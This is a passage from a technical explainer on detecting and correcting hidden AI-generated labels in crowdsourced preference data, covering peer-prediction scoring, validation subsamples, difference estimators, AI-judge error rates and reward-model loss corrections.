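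Two workers who copy the same chatbot look like colluders, even if they have never met, so the method could in principle find them. But the penalty suits a workforce in which most pairs do not collude, and if a chatbot were popular, every pair of its users would look like colluders. Occasional use would also be hard to detect. If every worker copied the same model on a random fifth of comparisons, any two workers would both copy it on only 4% of the comparisons they shared.

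In preference data, workers may agree unusually often because they consult the same AI model or because they have the same tastes, and their choices alone may not show which. *JABER* (2026), a quality-control method for annotation by people and AI models, allows for both explanations by estimating the probability that a label is correct together with the probability that the judges share a bias. An analyst can learn more by asking an AI model the same questions and checking which workers' answers match the model's.

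### Conditioning on an AI model's answers

Zhang, Pang, Zhu and Liu took this approach in *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (NeurIPS 2025). It builds on *peer prediction*, a family of methods that score people by how well their answers predict other people's. The idea, as *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) explains, is that honest and informative answers are more useful for predicting the truth and therefore for predicting what others report.

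Simply counting agreements would reward a worker who always gives the most common answer. An earlier method called *correlated agreement* prevents this by subtracting the rate at which a worker's answer to one question matches a peer's answer to a different question. But workers who consult similar AI models still score well, because their answers match on the same questions.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compare workers only within groups of questions to which the analyst's own AI model gave the same answer. For each question a worker has judged, the method:

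1. picks a random peer who judged the same question and adds a point if they agree;
2. picks another question that the peer judged and to which the AI model gave the same answer, and subtracts a point if the worker's original answer matches the peer's answer there;
3. averages the results within each group, then combines the groups in proportion to how often the AI model gave each answer.

The expected score is:

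$$S = \sum_k P(Z=k)\left[P(\text{agree on the same question} \mid k) - P(\text{agree across questions} \mid k)\right]$$

Here Z is the analyst's AI label and k is one of its possible values. With two options, answers agree if they are the same. On a longer scale, two answers count as agreeing if workers give both to the same question more often than expected by chance.

As an illustration, take the comparisons for which the analyst's model chose A, and suppose that people choose A in 60% of them. Two honest workers agree on 70% of these comparisons. The scores against an honest peer are then:

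| Worker | Agreement on the same comparison | Agreement across comparisons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges honestly | 70% | 52% | 0.18 |
| Submits the AI model's answer | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

In this group, a worker who copies the AI always answers A. They often agree with the peer, but no more often when the two judge the same comparison than when they judge different ones. Only honest workers notice details of a comparison that the AI's answer does not reveal.

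### The strong and weak assumptions

In practice a worker's AI answer may differ from the analyst's, because the models differ or because one model can answer differently each time. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask how much information the two AI answers share with each other and with people's judgements. Their measure compares how often two answers occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

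$$I(X_i;X_j \mid Z) = \sum_z P(z)\sum_{a,b}\left|P(a,b \mid z) - P(a \mid z)P(b \mid z)\right|$$

X_i and X_j are two workers' own judgements, and a and b are their possible answers. The measure is zero if the judgements are independent given the analyst's AI label. An honest worker's expected score is proportional to this measure.

The strong assumption is that the analyst's AI label accounts for nearly everything that workers' AI answers have in common with the truth and with each other. If this holds, no strategy can gain a worker more than a small amount, even carefully blending their own judgement with the AI's. The weak assumption is that, among questions given the same label by the analyst's AI, two people's judgements share more information than two AI answers, or an AI answer and a person's judgement. This is enough if, on each question, workers either judge for themselves, copy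 the AI or click at random.

Zhang and colleagues tested both assumptions with GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and three small open models. One dataset contained 3,459 social media comments, each labelled by five MTurk workers as hateful, offensive or toxic. The other contained 10,461 preference comparisons, each judged on a five-point scale by two ordinary labellers and two experts from Prolific.

The strong assumption failed because AI answers remained related to each other and to people's judgements even when the analyst used the same model as the worker. The weak assumption generally held when both used the same model, except for GPT-4 on the preference data, where two GPT-4 answers shared more information (0.256) than two people's judgements (about 0.225). This exception matters for feedback data because the task was comparing responses and GPT-4 was the most capable of the five models.

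### How well the scores found simulated cheaters

Neither dataset records who used AI, so Zhang and colleagues replaced some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% submitted an AI model's answers, up to 20% clicked at random, and up to 20% gave the most common answer nine times out of ten. They used the *AUC* to measure how well each method separated all three kinds of cheater from the original workers. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

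On the preference data, the average AUCs were:

| Model the cheaters used | Dawid–Skene | Correlated agreement | Conditioned agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Conditioning made a large difference only for GPT-4. With the weaker models, Dawid–Skene did as well or better, probably because workers who used them looked inaccurate. GPT-4's answers shared more information with people's judgements than two experts' answers did with each other, so workers who used it looked good until the analyst conditioned on GPT-4's own labels. In the worst tenth of trials with GPT-4, the AUC was 0.77 or lower for conditioned agreement and 0.41 or lower for Dawid–Skene, so Dawid–Skene sometimes ranked cheaters above honest workers.

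The method worked for GPT-4 even though part of the weak assumption failed, probably because at most a fifth of the workers submitted GPT-4's answers, so these workers' randomly chosen peers were mostly people. The failure would matter more if AI users made up most of the workforce. On the toxicity data with GPT-4, conditioned agreement reached 0.85 to 0.94 on the three labelling tasks, and the older methods trailed it by less.

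In nearly all the settings tested, AI labels for half the questions were enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement. If the analyst does not know which model workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating a score with each candidate model's labels and keeping the lowest. This worked best of the methods they compared when cheaters chose between two models and the analyst had labels from both. They did not test a case in which the cheaters' model was missing from the analyst's list.

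All five models date from 2023 or 2024, and there appears to be no published test of conditioned agreement with newer ones. Newer evidence casts doubt on the paper's claim that workers who each use a different model are easy to spot as outliers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, made the same errors on 400 preference pairs 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Workers using these models could therefore easily agree with each other. This overlap might also make conditioning easier, since one leading model's labels could partly substitute for another's. A small open model's labels would probably be a poor substitute, because the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07.

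### From a ranking of workers to a contamination share

Workers' scores do not show which of them used AI or how many did. In the earlier illustration, a worker who copies the AI on half of the comparisons scores 0.09, as does one who judges half of them honestly and clicks at random on the rest. In the GPT-4 test on preference data, some original workers scored below the cheaters' average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these workers may have had difficult comparisons or been cheating themselves.

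To estimate the share of workers who use AI, the developer can choose a threshold and flag every worker who scores below it. As with any other detector, the developer can measure the error rates on planted AI users and supervised workers, then correct the flag rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula. This requires recruiting workers whose behaviour is known, so agreement data alone is not enough.

The AUC gives only a rough idea of the precision to expect. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.85 would allow a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.77 each, and a J of 0.54. If 10 of the 50 workers in the running example used AI, the detector would flag about 17, nine of them honest. Even with exactly known error rates, the 95% interval for the share of AI users would run from below zero to about 45%. With 1,000 workers and the same share of AI users, it would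 be roughly 14% to 26%.

The running example also has only one label per comparison, so there is no agreement to measure. The developer would first have to give some comparisons to two or more workers. Even then, the estimate would be a share of workers, which can differ from π.

A worker's score also depends on their peers. In the illustration, an honest worker scores 0.18 if all the peers are honest. The same worker scores zero against a peer who copies the AI, because that peer gives the same answer to every comparison in the group. The honest worker's average score therefore falls to 0.14 if a fifth of the peers copy the AI and to 0.09 if half do. A threshold chosen in a clean pilot study would flag too many honest workers in a heavily contaminated workforce. To measure error rates that apply to the real data, the developer should score the supervised workers and the planted AI users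 against the ordinary workers, and use neither group as peers.

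## Collecting validation labels and correcting an evaluation

To correct a win rate with the mixture equation, a developer needs estimates of both π and m, the rate at which the workers' AI models choose A. A validation subsample avoids the need for either. The developer draws some comparisons from the dataset, has people judge them again under supervision, and uses the new labels to correct the recorded ones. This works only if the comparisons are drawn at random and people really make the new labels.

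### Drawing the subsample

In *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022) accept external validation data only from patients who are exchangeable with the study's own, meaning similar in everything that affects the errors. For feedback data, an internal subsample consists of comparisons from the dataset itself. An external sample might come from an earlier project with different prompts and workers, which saves money but is much harder to justify.

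In the simplest internal design, the developer draws 500 of the 10,000 comparisons in the running example at random, so each has a 5% chance of selection. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, require only that the analyst know each item's chance of selection and that no item's chance be zero. They wrote for social scientists who let AI models label many documents and have experts relabel a few. A developer could easily break the second condition by leaving out long technical comparisons because supervised people take too long to label them. In the earlier example with easy and hard comparisons, a subsample of only easy ones would put the preference for A at 65% instead of 55%.

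Comparisons can have different chances of selection if the average is weighted to account for them. Suppose the developer takes 250 of the 1,600 comparisons whose labels the detector flagged and 250 of the 8,400 others. Each supervised label then represents 6.4 comparisons in the flagged group and 33.6 in the other group. If people choose A in 65% of the flagged comparisons and 53.1% of the rest, a plain average of the 500 labels gives 59%, while the weighted average gives the correct 55%.

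Oversampling flagged comparisons makes the estimate worse here. The standard error of the weighted average is 0.027, compared with 0.022 for a simple random sample, because the unflagged comparisons, 84% of the total, get only half of the supervised labels. Oversampling flagged items helps when the recorded labels elsewhere are almost always right, as they might be in fact-checking, but people's preferences vary about as much in unflagged comparisons as in flagged ones. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports no benefit in a related case. In simulated audits of AI judges that compared web-browsing agents, oversampling the tasks on which a judge's verdicts on two agents differed gave intervals 0.146 wide, compared with 0.138 for a simple random sample.

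The subsample should also include recorded labels from many workers, because a few workers may produce most of the machine-made ones. Suppose that 10 of the 50 workers use AI for everything. If the developer picks five workers at random and rechecks 100 labels from each, there is a 31% chance that none of the five uses AI, and the subsample would then contain no sign of the problem. Rechecking ten labels from each of the 50 workers guarantees the right proportion of AI users. The supervised labels should come from many people too, since 500 labels from one person would measure that person's taste.

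### Making sure the labels are human

Asking online workers not to use AI is not enough, since an estimated 16% of those in the experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues used it despite deterrents. A stricter arrangement would have people work in a room without their phones, on computers that open only the labelling page, and pay them by the hour so that they gain nothing by rushing. At three minutes per comparison, 500 labels take 25 hours, which most developers can supervise. The people should come from the same workforce as the ordinary labellers.

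If supervision fails and a share c of the validation labels are machine-made, the full set of validation labels in the running example would favour A at a rate of 0.55 + 0.25c. With c at 5%, the rate would be 56.25%, a bias of 1.25 percentage points. This bias is smaller than the sampling error in a set of 500 labels, but larger in a set of 10,000. A correction that treats all the supervised labels as human cannot remove the bias.

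The worst case is a validation set collected in the same way as the original data. If a fifth of its labels were also machine-made, 60% of all its labels would favour A, as in the recorded data, and the developer would conclude that contamination had done no harm. The two sets would also agree slightly more often than two sets of human labels, since some pairs of labels would come from the same AI model. A close match is therefore reassuring only if the developer knows how people made the validation labels.

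### When people disagree

Supervision establishes that a person made a label, but the label may still be wrong. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, researchers carefully labelled 60 AI responses for leaks and omissions and compared their labels with the majority verdict of Prolific workers. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.62 for leaks and only 0.39 for omissions. In a dataset that Li used, two experts agreed on just 89% of 84 cases, even though they were judging only whether a web agent had completed its task.

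When the labels are preferences, a supervised person's choice is one sample of human opinion about that comparison. Suppose that in the running example any two people agree on 65% of comparisons, and that the workers' AI models also agree with a given person on 65%. The supervised labels will then match 65% of the recorded ones, however many of those were machine-made. A mismatch is therefore no evidence that a worker cheated, and replacing the recorded label with the supervised one would only swap one opinion for another.

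This doesn't matter much for a win rate, because the average of many single draws still estimates g without bias, but it does affect how a developer should spend the budget. One label on each of 500 comparisons gives a standard error of 0.022. Five labels on each of 100 comparisons cost the same but give 0.033, because they cover fewer comparisons. Collecting several labels on a few comparisons is still useful for learning how often people agree.

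### Inverting the error rates

One way to use the subsample is to treat each supervised choice as the truth and the recorded label as an imperfect test for it. A typical subsample would look like this:

| | Recorded as A | Recorded as B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised person chose A | 200 | 75 | 275 |
| Supervised person chose B | 100 | 125 | 225 |
| Total | 300 | 200 | 500 |

The recorded labels have a sensitivity of 200/275, or 0.727, and a specificity of 125/225, or 0.556, so Youden's J is 0.283. The Rogan–Gladen formula, applied here to choices of A instead of flags, corrects the recorded rate of 60% to (0.60 + 0.556 − 1) / 0.283, or 55%.

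The estimate is correct but very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.072 and a 95% interval from 41% to 69%. Dividing by such a small J multiplies every chance difference between the subsample and the full data by about 3.5. J is small mostly because one person's choice is a poor predictor of another's, not because AI made some of the labels. If people had made every recorded label, J would still be only 0.293.

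A developer could treat the measured error rates as exact, which would cut the standard error to 0.017 and give a much narrower interval, but the developer would know no more than before. Burstyn and Luta (2025), in *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios*, found this problem in a study of night work and breast cancer. The original researchers had checked women's reports of night shifts against payroll records, then corrected the odds ratio as if the resulting error rates were certain. They got 1.05, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.16. Burstyn and Luta used the same validation data but allowed for uncertainty in the error rates, and got 0.98, with an interval of 0.30 to 1.71. Only 58 of the patients in the validation data had worked nights, so the sensitivity among patients was far from certain.

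### The difference estimator

A second correction starts from the supervised labels and uses the recorded ones only to adjust for an unlucky draw:

$$\hat g = \bar Y_n + \lambda\,(\bar R_N - \bar R_n)$$

Here Ȳₙ is the share of the n supervised labels that favour A, R̄ₙ is the share of recorded labels that favour A on the same comparisons, and R̄_N is the share of recorded labels that favour A in the full data. The multiplier λ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose that 55% of the supervised labels favour A, while the recorded labels favour A in 62% of the subsample and 60% of the full data. The subsample seems to contain slightly too many comparisons that A tends to win, so the estimate drops from 55% to 53% with λ = 1, or to 54.4% with λ = 0.29.

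The formula contains neither π nor m. In a random subsample the two recorded shares are equal on average, so the adjustment averages zero regardless of the quality of the recorded labels, and the estimate stays centred on g for any λ fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) popularised the version with λ = 1 for combining a few measurements with many machine-learning predictions, and proved that its intervals are valid without any assumption about the algorithm that makes the predictions. Survey statisticians already knew this version as the *difference estimator* (Mozer, *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, 2026). With λ = 1, poor predictions can make the result less precise than the measurements alone, so *PPI++* (2023) introduced a λ that adapts to the quality of the predictions.

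The method of Egami and colleagues, design-based supervised learning, extends the idea to unequal chances of selection and to questions beyond a simple average. It first predicts the supervised choice for every comparison, using the recorded label and anything else that helps, such as response length. It then builds a corrected outcome for each comparison:

$$\tilde Y_i = \hat f_i + \frac{V_i}{p_i}\,(Y_i - \hat f_i)$$

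Here f̂ᵢ is the prediction, Yᵢ is the supervised choice (1 for A, 0 for B), pᵢ is the comparison's chance of selection, and Vᵢ is 1 if the comparison was selected and 0 if not. If a selected comparison had a 5% chance of selection, the formula multiplies its prediction error by 20, because it also represents about 19 similar comparisons that nobody rechecked. The average of these outcomes estimates g, and a regression with them as the dependent variable can show whether people's preference for A depends on factors such as the topic of the prompt. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a similar weighted version for opinion surveys.

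Egami and colleagues also show that even highly accurate labels can need correction. In one of their simulations, AI labels were right 90% of the time, yet the usual 95% confidence intervals from a regression on those labels contained the true value only 40% of the time.

### How much the recorded labels still add

The best λ depends on how closely the recorded labels track the supervised ones. Their covariance, C, is the share of comparisons where both favour A, minus the share expected by chance: 0.40 − 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.07. The variance of the estimate is:

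$$\frac{g(1-g)}{n} + \left(\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{N}\right)\left[\lambda^2 q(1-q) - 2\lambda C\right]$$

This is smallest when λ = C / (q(1 − q)) = 0.07 / 0.24, or about 0.29. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that inverting the error rates amounts to using the same formula with λ = 1/J, so all the methods fit on one scale:

| Method | λ | Standard error | 95% interval |
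|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised labels alone | 0 | 0.022 | 51% to 59% |
| Difference estimator, best λ | 0.29 | 0.021 | 51% to 59% |
| Difference estimator, λ = 1 | 1 | 0.026 | 50% to 60% |
| Inverting the error rates | 3.54 | 0.072 | 41% to 69% |

At best, the 10,000 recorded labels improve the estimate as much as 43 more supervised labels would. Using them in full (λ = 1) makes the estimate worse than ignoring them. Collecting more recorded labels would hardly improve it, since even an unlimited number would help only as much as about 45 more supervised labels.

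The main reason is that the difference estimator treats the recorded labels as predictions of what another person would choose, and people predict each other poorly. Even if every recorded label were human, the best standard error would still be about 0.021. Unlike the difference estimator, the mixture equation uses the fact that 8,000 of the labels are direct evidence of what people prefer. With the detector from the earlier example and a known m, it gave an interval for g of 53% to 57%. Matching that precision with supervised labels alone would take about 2,400 of them. But the interval is correct only if the detector's error rates apply to the real data, m is right, and workers' use of AI is unrelated to what they would have chosen.

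A developer can therefore use the two methods to check each other. The supervised labels give a wide interval, but it depends on few assumptions beyond random sampling. If the mixture correction gives an estimate well outside that interval, at least one of its assumptions is probably wrong.

The best λ has to be estimated from the data, which can make the results less precise in small samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that the guarantee in *PPI++*, that its intervals always improve on those from labelled data alone, holds only for large samples. For normally distributed data, the recorded labels help only if their correlation with the supervised labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of supervised labels. The correlation in the running example is 0.29, so the recorded labels would start to help at about 15 supervised labels, and 500 is ample. Using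 the same labels to choose λ and to calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the supervised labels in half, choosing λ on each half for use on the other, and averaging the two results.

### Tests with AI judges

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested these corrections on openly used AI judges, with a model judging every item and humans labeling a few. None of the work described here tried them on preference data with hidden machine-made labels.

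Chen and colleagues used real votes from Arena on three pairs of models, all involving Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same responses, and the researchers pretended to know only a random tenth of the human votes. They repeated the exercise 1,000 times for each pair and judge. The 90% intervals had these average widths:

| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Difference estimator, tuned λ | 0.27 to 0.30 |
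| Difference estimator, λ = 1 | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Inverting the error rates | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The judges' raw verdicts were much worse than any of these. For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the intervals from raw verdicts never contained the true win rate. The intervals from inverting the error rates always contained it, but mostly because they covered nearly every possible value. Chen and colleagues also proved that the difference estimator with λ = 1 is more precise than inversion in large samples unless the judge is perfect.

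These results don't show that the judges were worth using. A tenth of the votes came to 41 to 49 human labels per pair. By the usual formula, those labels alone would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the best corrected intervals.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, although they favour inverting the error rates. On older Arena data, their correction removed most of the bias in six models' win rates, and its 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. They also worked out when using human labels to correct a judge is better than using the same labels directly for the evaluation. If the models being compared are evenly matched and the judge makes both kinds of error equally often, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time. None of the seven judges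 they tried on Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. In the running example, no human judge could be good enough either, because two people agree only 65% of the time.

Li's audits follow the same pattern as the calculation above. With expert labels on 80 tasks, the average interval for the difference between two web agents was 0.158 wide without the judge, 0.176 with the judge at λ = 1, and 0.138 with the judge at the tuned λ. In a second dataset, where AI agents fixed software bugs, the judge narrowed the interval by only 5%.

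### Borrowed error rates

Lee and colleagues prefer inversion because it can work with external validation data. Suppose the developer borrows a validation set in which people chose A 70% of the time, and its recorded labels have the same sensitivity and specificity as in the running example. Those labels would favour A 64% of the time. The difference estimator with λ = 1 would then give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.64, or 66%, which is far too high, while inverting the error rates would still give 55%. In their simulations, inversion was also the only one of five methods that stayed unbiased when the share of correct answers differed between the two datasets.

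This advantage depends on transportability, which is hard to satisfy with preference data because, when one person's choice serves as the truth, the error rates depend on how divided people are. Suppose that exactly 70% of people would choose A in every comparison of the borrowed set. A human label would then favour A 70% of the time whether the supervised person had chosen A or B. J would be zero and the formula would fail, even if every worker were honest.

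A judge's error rates can also change even if the judge stays the same. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) analyses a judge that treats the same kind of work identically, whichever agent produced it. The judge's average error rates still differ between agents if one produces more of the work that is hard to judge. Taking a majority vote over several runs of the judge isn't a general remedy, because it can increase the bias as well as reduce it.

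The most damaging version of this problem arises when a developer measures error rates on one system and applies them to another. Fiedler tested it with multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, which have known answers. Two AI judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. In biology, Gemma was in fact 4.8 points more accurate. The methods estimated its lead as follows, in percentage points:

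| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Inversion, Qwen's error rates used for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Inversion, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Difference estimator, tuned λ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared error rates, both intervals lay entirely below zero, wrongly indicating a clear lead for the weaker model. The judges had recognised about 98% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Using each model's own rates removed this false certainty but widened the intervals to about 100 points or more. Only the difference estimator gave the correct sign, and it overstated the lead roughly threefold, possibly because of an unlucky split between the validation and test questions.

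The algebra shows why sharing error rates cannot repair a reversed comparison. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each model's answers that the judge accepts, the specificity cancels out of the corrected difference:

$$\frac{p_1 + Sp - 1}{J} - \frac{p_2 + Sp - 1}{J} = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{J}$$

The correction divides the raw gap by J, so it can only enlarge the gap. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers, which turns a raw gap of −12.7 into about −33. Even small differences in J between models can distort the result. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied and the judges' J did not differ significantly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

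Li found the same failure across many more systems. Reusing error rates from one agent raised the average error in comparisons from 4.3 to 6.7 points for web agents, and from 3.8 to 19.5 points for coding agents. The judges accepted failed work more often when it came from a stronger agent, perhaps because its mistakes looked more convincing. In epidemiology, Goldstein and colleagues consider differential error the most defensible default assumption, because error rates measured in small validation studies rarely justify treating two groups alike.

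### Machine-made labels that favour one system

Hidden machine-made labels can reverse a comparison in the same way. Suppose the developer in the running example also tests a third system, C, against B. People choose C 58% of the time, so C is better than A. AI models choose C only 60% of the time, because they favor its style less than A's. A fifth of the labels are again machine-made.

| | A against B | C against B | Apparent lead |
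|---|---|---|---|
| What people prefer | 55% | 58% | C by 3 points |
| Recorded labels | 60% | 58.4% | A by 1.6 points |
| Corrected with m = 0.80 for both | 55% | 53% | A by 2 points |
| Corrected with m = 0.80 for A and 0.60 for C | 55% | 58% | C by 3 points |

The shared correction divides the raw gap by 1 − π, which makes the wrong answer look slightly more convincing. The developer therefore has to measure m separately for each system. The contamination share may also need to be measured separately, since workers may use AI more often for a system that writes longer responses.

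The developer can avoid the problem by collecting supervised labels for both systems, but detecting a small difference takes many labels. With 500 labels for each system and the best λ, the standard error of the difference between A and C is about 3 points, as large as the difference itself. Distinguishing the two systems at the usual 95% level would take roughly 2,100 supervised labels for each.

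### Limits of the analogy with AI judges

A researcher who openly uses an AI judge can run it again on any item, including items that people have already labelled. A developer with contaminated data cannot reproduce the labelling this way, because the workers' models, prompts and habits of accepting or ignoring advice are unknown and may have changed during the project. The workers' labels exist only for the comparisons they saw, so error rates measured on anything else describe a different process.

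An open judge also makes every label, while hidden AI use is concentrated among certain workers. The standard errors above ignore this clustering. Drawing the same number of comparisons from every worker mostly solves the problem. Otherwise, the developer can resample whole workers, as with the detector.

The largest difference is in the human labels. Fiedler had an answer key, and Li had software tests for the coding agents. For preferences, Chen and colleagues and Lee and colleagues treated votes from a public website as the truth. Nobody watched those voters, and if some of them asked a chatbot which response was better, the AI judges' measured error rates are too low because the judges were partly agreeing with other AI models.

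## Correcting the training of a reward model

A developer can correct a win rate after collecting the labels because it is a single number, but a reward model learns its scores from thousands of individual labels, and no single subtraction can remove the bias afterwards. The developer has to adjust the training loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes, or change which labels the model trains on. Most published corrections assume that some labels are random reversals of people's real choices. Machine-made labels follow a different pattern, and correcting for random reversals can leave a reward model further from people's preferences than making no correction.

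### How much damage reversed labels do

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how random label reversals affect reward models. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of 160,800 training comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. Wu then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on each version and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with their original labels. Both sizes are smaller than commercial reward models, which typically have at least 7 billion parameters.

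The swaps sharply reduced the *reward margin*, the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. According to a curve Wu fitted to the results, swapping 16.3% of labels halves the margin in the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halves it in the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score, changed little. In the smaller model it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

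The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the two measures differ. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, a well-trained reward model scores A 0.85 points higher than B. Swapping a fifth of the labels lowers the recorded preference for A to 62% and the gap in scores to 0.49. Accuracy on this pair does not change, because it depends only on which response scores higher, and that is still A.

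A smaller margin is not harmful in itself. Halving every score has the same effect on later training as doubling the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, and the developer can adjust that penalty. But Wu also found damage that rescaling cannot fix. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest, a procedure called *best-of-N selection*. The reward model trained on the original labels then graded the selected responses. With no labels swapped, selection improved the grade by 0.335 points over a random response, though this gain may be overstated because the same model selected and graded the responses. The gain shrank as Wu swapped more labels, and it disappeared at 50%. Every corrupted model still gave its selected responses higher scores when it had more responses to choose from, so a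 developer could not detect the problem from those scores.

The damage also depended on which labels Wu swapped. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels at random, the smaller model reversed the clean model's ranking on 20% of test comparisons. It reversed 40% when Wu instead swapped the labels on the 30% of training comparisons with the smallest margins, close to the 44% from swapping half of all labels at random. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins led it to reverse 23%. This is a concern if workers use AI to label the comparisons they find hard to decide.

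Wu's swaps are a poor guide to how many machine-made labels a reward model can tolerate. A swapped label always contradicts the original, while an AI model often chooses what the worker would have chosen. When AI models differ from people, they may also differ consistently in the same direction, for instance by favouring longer responses.

### The correction for random flips

Natarajan and colleagues (2013) studied how to train classifiers on labels that had been randomly reversed, or flipped. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) adapts their approach to preference data, and its method applies to both direct preference optimisation and reward models.

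Let L(A) be the ordinary training loss when the label is A, and L(B) the loss when it is B. If a fraction ε of labels are random flips, the corrected loss for a comparison recorded as A is:

$$\hat L(A) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A) - \varepsilon\,L(B)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33 L(A) − 0.33 L(B), where L(A) is the loss for the recorded label and L(B) is the loss for the opposite label.

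The subtraction cancels the effect of the flips on average. Suppose that the true label is A. It stays A in 80% of cases and becomes B in 20%, so the average corrected loss is:

$$0.8\left[1.33\,L(A) - 0.33\,L(B)\right] + 0.2\left[1.33\,L(B) - 0.33\,L(A)\right] = L(A)$$

The two L(B) terms cancel, leaving exactly the loss that the true label would have given. The developer needs to know only how many labels are flipped, not which ones.

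The correction becomes unstable as the flip rate approaches one half. At 45%, the multipliers are 5.5 and −4.5, so small chance differences in the data have large effects. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels contain no information about what people chose. Training with a flip rate of ε needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without flips, according to the analysis by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. That is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

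The corrected loss also keeps pushing two scores apart after the model has learned the label. In ordinary training, the gradient with respect to the score difference shrinks as the model becomes confident. The correction adds a constant ε/(1 − 2ε) to the size of this gradient, which at a flip rate of 20% is a third of its ordinary maximum. A flexible model trained for long enough could therefore drive some scores apart without limit.

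The method worked well in tests on the problem it was designed for. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the preference labels, then trained language models to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. Reviews from models trained with an ordinary reward model averaged 0.78, compared with 0.94 for the corrected reward model and 0.99 for clean labels.

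Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a successor that avoids the runaway scores. Writing Δ for A's lead in score, their loss for a label of A is:

$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Apart from a constant, this is the ordinary loss for a model in which a fraction ε of labels are flipped. A label that strongly contradicts the reward model has almost no influence on training, because under the label-flip model it is probably flipped.

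Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm in their framework, which would be very useful if it held for real preferences. But they assume that each comparison has one right answer, which people would always give if there were no noise. If people split 70 to 30 and no labels are flipped, a developer who assumes a flip rate of 20% ends up with a preference of 83%, because the loss treats honest disagreement as noise.

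### Why machine-made labels are not random flips

Suppose that people choose A in 70% of comparisons of a certain kind, that AI models choose it in 95%, and that a fifth of the labels are machine-made. By the mixture equation, the recorded preference for A is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.95, or 75%. A developer who treats the machine-made labels as random flips would correct this to:

$$\frac{0.75-0.20}{1-0.40} \approx 0.92$$

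The flip correction increases the error from 5 percentage points to 22. Random flips pull a preference towards 50%, so the correction pushes it away from 50%. Here the machine-made labels had already pushed it away from 50%, and the correction pushes it further. On the reward model's scale, A's lead should be 0.85, but it is 1.10 without correction and 2.40 with the flip correction.

The result depends on how the AI models' preferences compare with people's. In each row below, a fifth of the labels are machine-made:

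| People choose A | AI models choose A | Recorded | After correcting for 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 75% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 83% |
| 70% | 30% | 62% | 70% |
| 45% | 80% | 52% | 53% |

The correction is right only in the third row, where the AI models' preference is exactly the reverse of people's. In the last row, contamination changes which response is ahead, and the correction leaves it that way.

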